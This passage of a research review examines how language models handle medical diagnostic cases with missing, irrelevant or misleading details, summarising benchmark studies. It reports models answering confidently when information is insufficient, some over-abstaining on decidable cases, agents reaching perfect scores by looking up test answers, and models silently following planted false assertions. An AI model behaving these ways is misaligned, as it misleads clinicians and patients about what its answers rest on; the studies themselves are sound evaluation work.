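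The Wells score has no item for travel or contraception, but the doctor subtracts two points if another diagnosis is at least as likely as a thrombosis. Suppose one of the women is tender along the deep veins and her painful calf is 3 cm larger than the other, and the starting chances already take both signs into account. Each sign scores one point. Before she answers the question, a strain is much more likely than a thrombosis, so the deduction brings her total to zero and she has the blood test. After she reports the journey and the contraception, a thrombosis is narrowly the most likely diagnosis, so the deduction no longer applies and she goes straight to a scan.

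According to Allenbrand (2026), in *DECIDE-Lab*, a medical test has value, before counting its costs, only if at least one possible result would change what the doctor does. The same logic applies to a question. In the simplest version, the doctor treats if the probability of disease is above a threshold. If failing to treat a clot does *m* times as much harm as treating someone unnecessarily, the threshold in Allenbrand's formula is 1/(1 + *m*).

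When *m* is 9, the threshold is 10%. All the women are above it whatever they answer, so the question cannot change the decision to treat. When *m* is 3, the threshold is 25%, and the doctor should treat only the women who report both travel and contraception. The question is useful for this decision whenever the threshold is between about 14% and 50%. The gain in accuracy is one percentage point in every case.

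Another question could improve accuracy more but help the patients less. Suppose the doctor asks whether there was a lump behind the knee before the pain began, and 60% of women with a ruptured cyst say yes, compared with 5% of the others. The best diagnosis for those who say yes is then a ruptured cyst, and the best achievable accuracy rises to 72.5%. But strains and ruptured cysts usually get much the same treatment, and under the NICE guideline the woman with the swollen calf would start with a blood test whichever answer she gave. A test designer who ranked questions only by how much they improved accuracy would keep the one about the lump and drop the one about the journey.

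Meder and Nelson (2012), in *Information search with situation-specific reward functions*, used computer searches to find situations where the conflict between improving accuracy and earning money was especially strong, then tested them on volunteers. In one experiment, participants learned to classify items from feedback about the correct category. They then tended to choose the clue that most improved their accuracy, even when another would have earned them more money, a mistake that a badly designed score can also produce.

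Measuring uncertainty instead of accuracy also has a drawback, because useful information can increase uncertainty. Willis uses entropy, a measure that is zero when one diagnosis is certain and rises as more diagnoses become plausible. For the 100 women, entropy starts at 1.16 bits. Asking about travel and contraception reduces it to 1.09 on average, but for the 16 women who report both, it rises to 1.27 because a strain and a thrombosis are now almost equally likely. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* gives a more extreme example, in which a screening test raises the probability of a disease from 0.5% to 50%. The result is very informative, yet it leaves the doctor much less certain. So a model that asked a good question could reasonably end up less confident in its answer.

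### Answer keys and the highest achievable score

Suppose a researcher writes a vignette about one of the eight women who had a thrombosis and reported both facts, then shortens it by deleting the journey and the contraception. The answer key still lists "thrombosis", her actual diagnosis. But in this clinic, 70% of patients who fit the remaining text have a strain, so "strain" is the best-supported single answer, yet it is marked wrong. A model that answers "thrombosis" gets the mark, although the text gives no good reason to put that diagnosis first.

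If the researcher shortened all 100 cases in this way and used each woman's true diagnosis as the key, no model could be expected to score 100%. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) define Bayes accuracy as the best average accuracy any predictor could achieve with the information available. They calculate it by averaging the probability of the most likely answer for each text over all the texts. For the 100 women, Bayes accuracy is 70% without the two facts and 71% with them.

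Dai and colleagues can calculate this ceiling exactly because they generate their cases from rules they wrote. One set of these non-medical cases is about whether companies will default on their debts. The team can lower the ceiling by hiding more of each case. Nobody knows the true probabilities behind a typical medical vignette, so researchers would have to estimate the ceiling, perhaps by asking a panel of doctors how likely each diagnosis is given only the text. The Nantes team tried to include all the necessary facts in every vignette, so the ceiling on its test should be near 100%, except where the expected diagnosis was only the most probable one.

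A model can beat the ceiling by luck. If a researcher drew 100 women at random from a large population with the same proportions, always answering "strain" would usually score between 61% and 79%. Luck would be an unlikely explanation for a score of 95%. Dai and colleagues point out that AI agents can get perfect scores by looking up the test answers, but the same predictions fall below the ceiling when scored against the true probabilities. Training on published vignettes could give a language model a similar advantage.

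The choice of cases also affects the score. If the researcher shortened only the thrombosis cases, a model that answered "thrombosis" for every painful calf would score 100% even if it were bad at diagnosis. The best achievable accuracy also differs between clinics because, as Willis notes, diseases are more common in some settings than in others. In a hospital clinic where 50 of the women had a strain, 40 a thrombosis and ten a cyst, asking about travel and contraception would raise it from 50% to 61%, compared with a gain of one percentage point in the first clinic.

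A fairer key for the shortened vignette would list a strain as the most likely diagnosis and a thrombosis as the one to rule out. The researcher could instead ask the model for a probability for each diagnosis and compare its answers with 70%, 20% and 10%. *ProbabilityBench* does this, with a penalty that reaches zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. A model that gave a strain a 99% probability would score worse than one that gave it 70%, even though both ranked it first.

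## What do models do when details are missing?

Several research teams have hidden parts of complete written cases and given the rest to language models. In *MedClarify*, Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) used 170 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a picture quiz for doctors, and 299 from MediQ and MedQA, two sets of exam-style cases. A language model sorted the text of each of the 469 cases into symptoms, social history, past medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and imaging results. The team then hid one of these categories at a time and asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, for a diagnosis.

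Hiding the laboratory findings lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, and hiding the imaging results lowered it by 16.6. Hiding the symptoms lowered it by 7.2 points, and hiding the physical examination lowered it by 7.1.

Even a perfect diagnostician would have lost points on the shortened cases, as with the painful calves, because the team scored each one against the diagnosis of the full case. Nobody estimated the best achievable score for the shortened cases, so the drops show how much the hidden text contributed to Llama's score, but not how much of the loss a better model could have avoided.

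### Getting the details back by asking

Wong and colleagues also built MedClarify, a system that generates follow-up questions about missing details. It lists candidate diagnoses with a confidence for each, drafts several questions, and picks the one that should most reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis. A second language model, which has access to the full record, answers as the patient. The system then updates its list using Bayes' rule and repeats the process.

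On the Image Challenge cases, these questions raised accuracy by 11.5 points when the laboratory results were hidden and by 23.7 points when the imaging was hidden. The 23.7-point gain is larger than the 16.6-point loss from hiding imaging because the loss is an average over all three sets of cases, and imaging probably matters more in a picture quiz.

Ordinary follow-up questions, which the same model wrote without calculating their value, recovered only 1.7 and 0.9 points on those cases. But when the team hid all six headings at once, MedClarify gained 26.9 points over a model that answered immediately, and ordinary questions accounted for about 21 of them. Almost any sensible question will probably help when nearly everything is missing, but if only the blood tests are missing, the model has to ask about those.

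With everything hidden, a newer model, GPT-5.1, got 48.1% of the MediQ cases right using ordinary questions and 50.4% using MedClarify's questions. The simulated patient gave clear yes-or-no answers, which made the task easier than a real conversation. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be too optimistic because real patients hedge, forget and contradict themselves.

### What the drops mean for a first visit

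The two largest drops came from hiding information that is often unavailable at a first visit, when the patient may not have had a scan. MedClarify's questions could recover a laboratory result only because it was already in the record. In a clinic, answering the same question would require taking a blood sample and waiting for the result.

Llama lost only 7.2 points without the symptoms, but it still had any laboratory and imaging results in the case, so the small drop also doesn't show that symptoms matter less than tests at a first visit. If the woman with giant cell arteritis had already had a biopsy of the artery at her temple, a model could identify the disease from the biopsy report without knowing about her jaw pain. The original vignette has no biopsy, and her jaw pain is one of the main reasons to suspect the disease. To measure the value of symptoms early on, researchers would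 have to remove the test results from every case, then compare versions with and without the symptoms.

The experiment with all six headings hidden is closer to the start of a visit. One example opens with a 50-year-old man who has had severe lower chest pain for an hour. The expected diagnosis is acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. Ordinary questions were mostly about his heart, lungs and circulation, and the model settled on acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. MedClarify asked about back pain, vomiting and alcohol, and reached pancreatitis. Still, a doctor who heard only the opening sentence would be right to worry about his heart first.

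Removing whole categories of information is also imprecise, since one symptom may matter more than the other ten. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rank the clues in 40 published cases of rare diseases. The clinicians then prepared matched versions of each case, removing the name of the diagnosis, then the strongest clue, then the two strongest. In the vaguest version, they also removed or blurred details such as age and the timing of events. The accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, fell from 95.0% to 32.5%.

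The starting figure may be inflated, because the full narratives could include the name of the diagnosis. The communication scores are more informative. On the vaguest cases, clinicians still rated GPT-4o-mini's communication at 0.88 out of 1, while diagnostic precision had fallen to 0.45. A reader could not have told from the style of the answer that the decisive clue was missing.

### Is there enough to decide?

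Researchers can't tell from a lower score on a shortened case whether the model should have answered at all. Abstention means declining to give a diagnosis because there is too little information. To judge whether a model was right to abstain, researchers need cases where they know whether the remaining facts are enough to make a diagnosis.

Watanabe and colleagues built such cases for *ClinDet-Bench* (February 2026) from clinical scores like CHADS2, where arithmetic shows whether the missing items could change the result. They wrote 94 cases based on 16 scores and asked eight models to choose between "met", "not met" and "unable to determine". They tested each model only on scores whose rules it had already explained correctly, so wrong answers were unlikely to come from not knowing the rules.

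The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Where there are two figures, the first is for a plain prompt and the second is for a prompt with instructions to reason step by step and to choose "unable to determine" if unsure, plus a warning that the user would go to prison if the model made mistakes.

| Model | Complete cases (plain prompt) | Incomplete, but enough to decide | Too little to decide |
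|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93 | 85 / 85 | 11 / 57 |
| o3-pro | 100 | 97 / 97 | 34 / 47 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 82 / 86 | 57 / 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 100 / 100 | 43 / 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 93 / 93 | 57 / 77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95 | 81 / 62 | 64 / 86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 89 / 89 | 32 / 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 80 / 72 | 62 / 69 |

All eight models were nearly perfect on complete cases but often answered when they should have abstained. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.2 recognized only 11% of the cases that had too little information.

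The team examined 125 wrong answers from a third prompt, which asked only for step-by-step reasoning. In 102 of them (81.6%), the model had assumed a plausible value for a missing item, such as no past stroke, and calculated a result from it. In another 18, the model treated the missing items as a reason to abstain or to choose the more severe result.

Watanabe and colleagues overstate their finding when they conclude that reducing premature answers inevitably increases needless abstention. Across all combinations of model and prompt, those that did better on one kind of incomplete case tended to do worse on the other, with a correlation of -0.45. But in six of the eight models, the cautious prompt improved results on undecidable cases without lowering them on decidable ones. Only Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 did worse on decidable cases. Each figure rests on about 30 cases or fewer,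 so small losses could have gone unnoticed.

The researchers did not test any clinicians. They assumed human performance would be 100% because the task is arithmetic. That is true of a careful doctor with time to work it out, but perhaps not of a tired one at the end of a shift.

*Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) includes an experiment on distinguishing two kinds of brain tumor using scans with some slices removed. A neuroradiologist who reviewed a sample of 30 reduced cases was unsure in all of them. GPT-5.4 abstained on 73.3% of the reduced scans of one type and 90.0% of the other. Explicitly telling it to abstain when the evidence was insufficient raised these figures to 80.0% and 97.8%, while abstention on complete scans stayed at 3.3% for one type and rose from 8.9% to 10.0% for the other. At least on this task,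 the instruction made the model more cautious almost only where caution was appropriate. However, missing slices may be easier to notice than a question missing from a patient history.

### Counting facts instead of checking them

In October 2026, largely the same team criticized its own benchmark. The team had made the incomplete cases by removing items from complete ones, step by step. The result is often still certain after one removal but usually isn't after four. A model could therefore do fairly well by counting the facts present, without checking whether the missing ones mattered.

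In *When to Stop Asking*, Watanabe and colleagues tested whether a model could tell if a case was decidable, regardless of how much information was missing. They built 120 pairs of incomplete cases, one decidable and one not, with the same number of missing items and about the same length. The model had to pick the decidable one, so guessing would be wrong half the time. The researchers then added one relevant fact to one of the cases without changing the right answer.

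Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 made errors on 34.2% of the original pairs. Adding a relevant fact that settled nothing raised errors to 52.5% when it went to the undecidable case and lowered them to 23.3% when it went to the decidable one. The other four models' error rates moved in the same directions. All five models were more inclined to treat a case as settled when it contained more relevant facts. In a consultation, this bias could lead a model to stop after several informative answers, before asking the decisive question.

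Reasoning helped a great deal. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 made two errors on the 120 original pairs and six when the extra fact went to the undecidable case, a difference that could be due to chance. But Claude Opus 4.5 still clearly showed the bias at its high setting, where its error rate rose from 12.5% to 23.3%.

*ClinDet-Bench* is thus a poor guide to how models with long reasoning behave. But in the new test, the model is told that one of the two cases contains enough information, which is help it would not get in a clinic. Watanabe and colleagues have not tested whether the same bias appears when a model judges a single case or collects facts one by one.

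### Answering too soon and asking too long

Most diagnoses have no scoring rule, so someone has to judge whether a history is sufficient. In *Ask Before You Diagnose*, Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026) had psychiatrists make that judgment for Safe-Psych, a set of 1,048 real notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. Each note has up to five parts, starting with the presenting symptoms and continuing through psychiatric history, examinations and other diagnoses. Two psychiatrists independently decided whether the full note supported a diagnosis and, if so, which part first made it possible. A third settled disagreements.

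The psychiatrists worked from the same anonymized records that the models would see. The team did not use the hospital's diagnoses because the hospital's doctors had met the patients and might have known things not in the notes. The psychiatrists agreed on whether the information was sufficient in 90.4% of cases, though this figure is high partly because most notes were clearly sufficient.

The team tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on English translations. Even when given the full note and explicitly allowed to abstain, most models diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that the psychiatrists thought had too little information. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, diagnosed over 90% of them. Mistral-3.1-24B diagnosed fewer of them, but it also declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the cases that did have enough information. Only 9% of the notes, fewer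 than a hundred, had too little information, so the exact rates are uncertain.

The first part of the notes most closely resembles an early encounter. When prompted for a diagnosis with no mention of clarification, GPT-5.4 requested more information in about a quarter of the cases that needed it at that stage, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in more than half. Diagnoses made before the psychiatrists considered the information sufficient were less accurate than those made after.

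The psychiatrists had read the whole note before they marked where a diagnosis became possible. Knowing how a case ends can make its beginning seem more informative than it was, so they may have placed that point too early. If so, the models diagnosed even more prematurely than their scores indicate. Some details were also missing because the team had removed them to protect patients, not because of how psychiatrists take a history. These included quotations, references to particular relatives, and some injuries and other illnesses.

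A model can hold back from a diagnosis either to get more information or to have a doctor take over. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) made these separate options. They showed each model 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the recorded evidence for 50 computer-generated patients, which gave 200 situations, without telling it how much was hidden. The model could choose a diagnosis from a list, ask for one more item or hand the case to a clinician.

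The three models tested, all from 2026, were Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. They did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen asked for more information in 80% of cases at the lowest level of evidence, and still asked in half of them once it had all the evidence. Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had three quarters of the evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra handed cases to a clinician more often than Gemini did.

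These figures show that the models behave very differently, but we can't tell from them which behavior is best because nobody labeled the right action for each situation. GPT-5.6 Terra also ran with reasoning turned off, and Watanabe and colleagues had found that reasoning makes a large difference.

Yang and Wu tested whether Qwen asked useful questions by comparing the item it chose with one drawn at random from the same patient's hidden evidence. Qwen offered a diagnosis in 67.6% of the 105 cases after its own choice and in 57.1% after a random item. It was correct in 43.8% of all cases after its own choice and in 38.1% after a random item. Both differences could be due to chance, and the share of its diagnoses that were correct was no higher after its own questions. Those questions may have made Qwen more willing to offer a diagnosis without making it better at diagnosis.

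Missing details don't explain every failure on a partial case. In *CLIMB* (2026), GPT-5.6 had trouble finding both diseases in simulated patients who had two, even with the full record. A test of how missing information affects diagnosis therefore needs the complete case as a control.

Current systems also give definite answers too readily when they can search a real patient record themselves. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether staff had followed a protocol. The systems could answer yes or no, or report that data were missing or that the case was medically ambiguous. The best system got 76.1% right. All 16 answered yes or no to undecidable cases more often than they withheld such an answer from decidable ones. The task was to audit past care, not to diagnose, and a panel of models, checked against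 clinicians on a sample, supplied the reference answers.

### Taking away the right option

Some researchers leave the case alone and remove the correct answer instead. In *When Confidence Fails* (August 2026), Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues took 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They counted choosing it as correct abstention. GPT-4o chose it 38.2% of the time and GPT-5 19.2%.

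But the cases contained enough information for a diagnosis. Suppose a question describes the woman with the sore temple and aching jaw and offers migraine, a jaw disorder, a small clot and "insufficient information". The text still points to giant cell arteritis, which is not on the list. The most accurate reply would be "none of these", and a model that makes the correct diagnosis could reasonably reject "insufficient information" as false. The results show how models respond when the correct answer is missing from the list, which is a different problem from missing details in the history.

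GPT-5 abstained less often than GPT-4o, but its confidence ratings were a better warning. It reported an average confidence of 69% on the altered questions, down from 81% on the originals, while GPT-4o's average fell only from 91% to 86%. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with high confidence on 18.6% of the altered questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o.

The same team also added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete, but these barely changed the models' accuracy or confidence. The team sees this as a failure to respond to uncertainty. Yet the questions had not changed, so a model was arguably right to ignore the warning and rely on the text.

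In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) tested newer models in July and examined the two kinds of removal separately. When the right answer was missing, the extra option read "None of the other answers is correct". When the patient's description was missing, leaving only the final question and the answers, the extra option read "There is not enough information to answer this question". The table shows how often each model still chose a wrong option on 100 questions in the style of the US licensing exam.

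| Model | Right answer removed | Patient description removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12% | 17% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6% | 15% |

When the right answer was removed from 200 of the Indian exam questions, the same four models chose a wrong option 25% to 41% of the time. In the August study, GPT-4o did so in 62% of cases and GPT-5 in 81%. Newer models probably account for some of the improvement, and the more accurate wording of the extra option may account for the rest. When the description was removed from the Indian questions, all four models still chose an answer 86% to 92% of the time, but this result isn't useful because many of the questions are so short that the final line is enough to answer them.

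Multiple-choice tests also make abstention easy by listing it as an answer. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found that offering an explicit option to abstain increased abstention far more than altering the question did. Open-ended vignettes usually include no such option. The Nantes prompt, for instance, called for a final diagnosis every time.

### Deleted text and unasked questions

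When a researcher deletes a detail from a finished case, the rest of the case still reads as if someone had known that detail. Removing the jaw pain from the giant cell arteritis vignette, for example, leaves the dimmed sight in place. But in a real visit, a doctor who never thought of the disease might ask about neither. Details tend to go missing in groups because what a doctor asks depends on what the doctor suspects. A doctor who is sure that a painful calf is a strain has little reason to ask about flights, contraception or a previous clot.

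Deleting a symptom can also leave a test in the case with no reason for ordering it, such as a biopsy that the doctor ordered because of jaw pain. The remaining text can still give the diagnosis away, and a model that gets it right has not dealt with the kind of gap that a real patient would present.

Exam writers normally include everything important, so a reader can reasonably assume that a patient had no stroke if the case doesn't mention one. In notes from a hurried first conversation, the same omission may only mean that nobody asked. The most common error in *ClinDet-Bench* is filling a gap with a likely value, which is sensible for many exam questions but dangerous when reading a real history.

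Deleting text crudely can make it obvious that something is missing. In another part of the July study, Afrasyab removed the second half of the user's last message from 50 HealthBench conversations. Of the 33 shortened messages that were audited, 24 broke off in the middle of a word, a cue that a model doesn't get when a patient leaves out a detail. Another problem was that 14 of the 33 could still be answered.

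Graders disagreed about the replies, and automatic grading may make models look safer than they are. GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own answers as overconfident, while models from other companies rated 30% of them that way. In a sample of 50 replies from all four models, the stricter of two independent clinicians judged that 52% handled the missing information properly, while the model graders accepted between 66% and 84%.

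Failing to ask for missing details can lower a model's accuracy more than errors in diagnosing from complete information. To fill in a missing detail, the model has to notice the gap, think of the question and then use the reply. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 69% with the full information and 35% when it had to gather the information itself.

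*ClinTraceBench* (2026) comes closer to testing how models handle details that nobody mentioned. It includes 1,500 questions about facts that never came up in conversations based on medical records, so the right answer is always "insufficient information". With the whole conversation history, a version of Anthropic's Sonnet model gave that answer 74.7% of the time and the smaller Haiku 90.7%. With no patient information, Sonnet gave it 20.4% of the time and Haiku never did. The models gave the right answer more often with some context than with none, but less often when earlier visits were added to the most recent one.

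## What do irrelevant or misleading details do?

Patients leave things out and also mention things unrelated to their illness. The invented case of giant cell arteritis ends with one such detail, that the woman's grandson has a cold. A researcher could replace that sentence with others, some of which would be a fair reason to reconsider the diagnosis.

| Last sentence of the case | Kind of detail | Should it change the diagnosis? |
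|---|---|---|
| Her grandson has a cold. | Neutral extra fact | No |
| She jokes that her taxes are a migraine. | Medical word in a non-medical sense | No |
| Her neighbor has migraines. | Someone else's unrelated condition | No |
| HER GRANDSON HAS A COLD!! | Change of tone or spelling | No |
| Her daughter thinks it is only stress. | Remark that plays the symptoms down | Hardly, because it contains no new fact |
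| She had migraines in her thirties. | Misleading detail | It makes migraine more likely, but her jaw and her sight still favor giant cell arteritis |

The line between relevant and irrelevant details is not sharp. If a daughter had seen her mother have the same headache every spring for ten years, her account would be real evidence. Tone can matter too, since "my jaw sort of aches, maybe" describes a less definite symptom than "my jaw aches".

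To measure the effect of mentioning the neighbor's migraines, the researcher gives a model two versions of the case that differ only in the last sentence. Suppose the model names giant cell arteritis in 92 of 100 runs when that sentence says the grandson has a cold, and in 71 of 100 when it says the neighbor has migraines. The two sentences are about the same length and in the same place, so neither extra text nor position explains the difference. Running the cold version another 100 times shows how much the count varies by chance. If the second count is 90, chance is unlikely to explain the drop to 71. The researcher then needs to test many such pairs, because one case can't show how common the effect is.

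A detail can change many diagnoses without changing overall accuracy, for example by turning ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) therefore counts a flip whenever the two versions of a case lead to different diagnoses, or only one of them leads to a diagnosis.

### Medical words in irrelevant sentences

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, made paired versions of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Their test, MedDistractQA, was released in April 2025. They took a medical term from one of the wrong answers to each question, had GPT-4o write a clinically irrelevant sentence using the term, and inserted that sentence into the question. The sentence was a joke or figure of speech in one version of the test, and in the other it attributed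 the condition to someone else, such as a relative or a pet.

One question describes a six-year-old boy with red urine and asks what kind of virus is responsible. The added sentence is a joke about a mystery novel with a plot as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called this "a direct clue" and chose a virus with single-stranded DNA, although it noted that such a virus doesn't typically cause urinary infections.

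Accuracy fell by 2.2 to 17.8 percentage points with the figures of speech and by 1.3 to 17.9 points with other people's conditions, depending on the model. Proprietary models lost just under 4 points on average and general open-source models almost 11. The most robust models included o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o's references to clues suggest that exam technique is part of the problem, because unlike patients, exam writers rarely include details for no reason.

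Extra medical training made no significant difference overall, and neither did telling the models to ignore irrelevant information. The team also tested retrieval, which here meant giving a model relevant passages from a medical textbook. On the original questions, without the distracting sentences, the effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 1.9. This shows that textbook passages can themselves distract a model, but not whether they would help a model ignore distracting sentences.

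A month later, *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) added figures of speech to 2,904 questions that neurosurgeons use to prepare for their board exams. Scores fell by 5.6 to 20.4 points for general open-source models and by 1.4 to 6.7 points for proprietary models. Six of the 28 models passed on the original questions, and one of those six failed on the altered ones.

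Some distracting sentences lower accuracy far more than others. Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, had an open model write eight candidate sentences for every wrong option, then kept the one that pulled that model furthest from the right answer. Nine other open models lost 19 to 32 points of accuracy on these questions, compared with 7 to 13 on MedDistractQA. *EXCISE* is a deliberate stress test, so its larger losses don't estimate the effect of the extra details a talkative patient might give. Two PhD students in geriatric epidemiology checked 100 of the questions, and neither thought any of the added sentences changed the correct answer.

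An irrelevant sentence can also raise a score. Four models averaged 40.8% accuracy when the sentence pointed to a wrong option and 78.5% when it pointed to the right one. When Hong and colleagues blocked the models' attention to the sentence, accuracy was about 65% either way.

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B labeled a remark about an aunt's parrot a red herring but still used it as a clue. This may be why instructions to ignore irrelevant details help so little. The team's own remedy relies on the model's internal representations instead of its stated judgment. It blocks attention to each sentence in turn, finds the one that most influences the answer, and removes it only if those representations show that it fits poorly with the rest of the case. On three models, this raised accuracy on the targeted questions by 16.7 to 22.8 points and lowered it on the original questions by about 2. The parrot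 remark is clearly out of place in a case about blood cells, but the method may work less well on details that mislead because they fit, such as the woman's own history of migraines.

### Extra answers are a different test

Exam writers call wrong answer options "distractors", and researchers also use the word for distracting sentences. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) added wrong options without changing the patient's history. They tested 17 models, including GPT-5.2, and accuracy fell as the number of options grew. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, lost 7 points on licensing-exam questions with a second wrong option and another 4 with a third.

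Some loss of accuracy is expected when options are added, since a model that guesses is right half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. The models also became less likely to choose "none of the above" when it was the right answer. These results are useful for judging multiple-choice tests, but they don't show how a model would handle a rambling history, and they don't carry over directly to open-ended vignettes, which have no answer options.

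### Capital letters and dramatic language

In *The Medium is the Message* (June 2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered patients' messages in nine ways. They added typos, extra spaces, exclamation marks, and dramatic or hesitant language, changed the capitalization, and swapped or removed the patient's gender. They tested the effects on GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med, all of which are now old.

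After subtracting the ordinary variation between replies to the same message, the team found that the alterations changed the advice on whether to manage at home in about 7% more cases on average, and dramatic language changed it in almost 13% more. Wrong advice to manage at home rose by about 4 percentage points.

The team also had the models diagnose exam and dermatology cases in their own words. Altering the written vignettes lowered accuracy by 7.5 points on average. The loss was 7.7 points for swapping gender, 8.0 for capital letters and 8.7 for extra spaces. These different changes had oddly similar effects. Any departure from tidy text may be enough to cause the loss, or something else may have differed between the original and altered runs. Gender can also be relevant to the diagnosis. The team excluded conditions specific to one sex, but many others, including giant cell arteritis,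 are more common in one sex.

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, gave altered cases to models and 36 medical students, and concluded that gender and tone influenced the models more than the students. Their evidence is weak. They used mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the altered one. A model that always answers "no" never changes its answer, yet it scores zero, the same as a model that answers at random. The models in this study almost never recommended managing at home, so low scores on that question don't show that they were unstable.

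The team also found that AI-written summaries and conversations changed the students' recommendations more than they changed the models'. But no student saw two versions of the same case, so part of that change may be ordinary disagreement between students.

### Friends, authorities and normal blood tests

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, used pairs to study disposition. They wrote 60 vignettes and made 16 versions of each, varying the patient's race and sex, whether anything made care hard to get, and whether the patient reported someone else's opinion of the symptoms. They tested ChatGPT Health in January 2026, when it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini.

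Half the vignettes were borderline, meaning that two neighboring levels of urgency were both reasonable. In these, the recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 responses (3.3%) without an outside opinion and in 32 of 240 (13.3%) with one, or four times as often. The study's odds ratio of 11.7 comes from a model that accounts for differences between vignettes, and does not mean that shifts were nearly 12 times as likely.

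The paper's abstract describes these opinions as friends and family playing down symptoms, but according to the methods section, some were false alarms. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were toward less urgent care. Of the 32 recommendations that shifted after an outside opinion, 30 were still clinically acceptable. In cases with one clearly correct level of urgency, the opinions had no significant effect. This is good evidence that a friend's remark can change a close decision, but not that it often turns a safe recommendation into a dangerous one.

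Normal test results, a more medical-looking detail, had a much larger effect in one vignette about a man with suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 versions that contained only his symptoms but in none of the 16 that added the results, although normal blood tests do not make a suicidal patient safer.

The kind of misleading statement also matters. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) added a false sentence to each of 8,627 multiple-choice questions. The sentence either gave made-up evidence for a wrong option or simply asserted that the option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose that option 21% of the time after the made-up evidence and 49% after the bare assertion.

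The assertion raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 points when it came from an authority, but by only 4 points when it came from the patient. Some deference is reasonable, since a doctor should also give more weight to a specialist's letter than to a patient's guess. But on a subset of questions where the assertion had no stated source, 87% of GPT-5.4's replies did not mention it, so a reader often could not tell what had influenced the answer.

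### Doctors get distracted too

Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that doctors would use common sense to filter out irrelevant details, but they did not test any doctors. Psychologists in Rotterdam had already shown that plausible details can mislead doctors.

*Exploring the role of salient distracting clinical features* (Mamede, Splinter and colleagues, 2012) examines findings that strongly suggest a disease the patient does not have. For example, a patient whose muscles are weak because of an overactive thyroid might also take a statin, a cholesterol drug that can cause muscle disease. When 34 junior doctors made quick diagnoses, 43% were correct and 21% were errors that the researchers attributed to such findings. When the doctors had to list the evidence for and against each possibility, 52% were correct and 12% were errors of this kind. Listing the evidence did not help 50 medical students,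 perhaps because they knew too little to recognize which findings mattered.

The researchers had attributed those errors to the distracting findings only afterward. A later experiment by Mamede's group, *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?* (2014), tested that explanation directly. In it, 72 junior doctors diagnosed 12 cases, some without a distracting finding and some with one near the beginning or the end. In complex cases, accuracy fell from 43% without the finding to 18% when it came early. Accuracy was 36% when the finding came late, but this smaller drop could be due to chance.

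In *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024) then gave the cases to ChatGPT and asked for the most likely diagnosis, without a list of options. The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses across simple and complex cases.

| | No distracting finding | Finding near the beginning | Finding near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior doctors | 54 | 39 | 44 |
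| ChatGPT 4.0 | 58 | 25 | 34 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 50 | 33 | 33 |

ChatGPT 4.0's accuracy fell more than the doctors' did, but the difference was not statistically significant. There were only 12 cases, so its fall from 58% to 25% amounts to about four diagnoses. In two other experiments, descriptions of rude or distrustful patients lowered the accuracy of both the doctors and ChatGPT 4.0. Seeing a similar-looking case beforehand lowered the doctors' accuracy by about 15 percentage points but did not lower ChatGPT's.

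These distracting findings are misleading but relevant. In one case, the distracting findings were that a patient with stomach cancer smoked, took anti-inflammatory painkillers, and had a father who had had a stomach ulcer. Such painkillers can cause ulcers, so a careful reader should consider an ulcer more likely.

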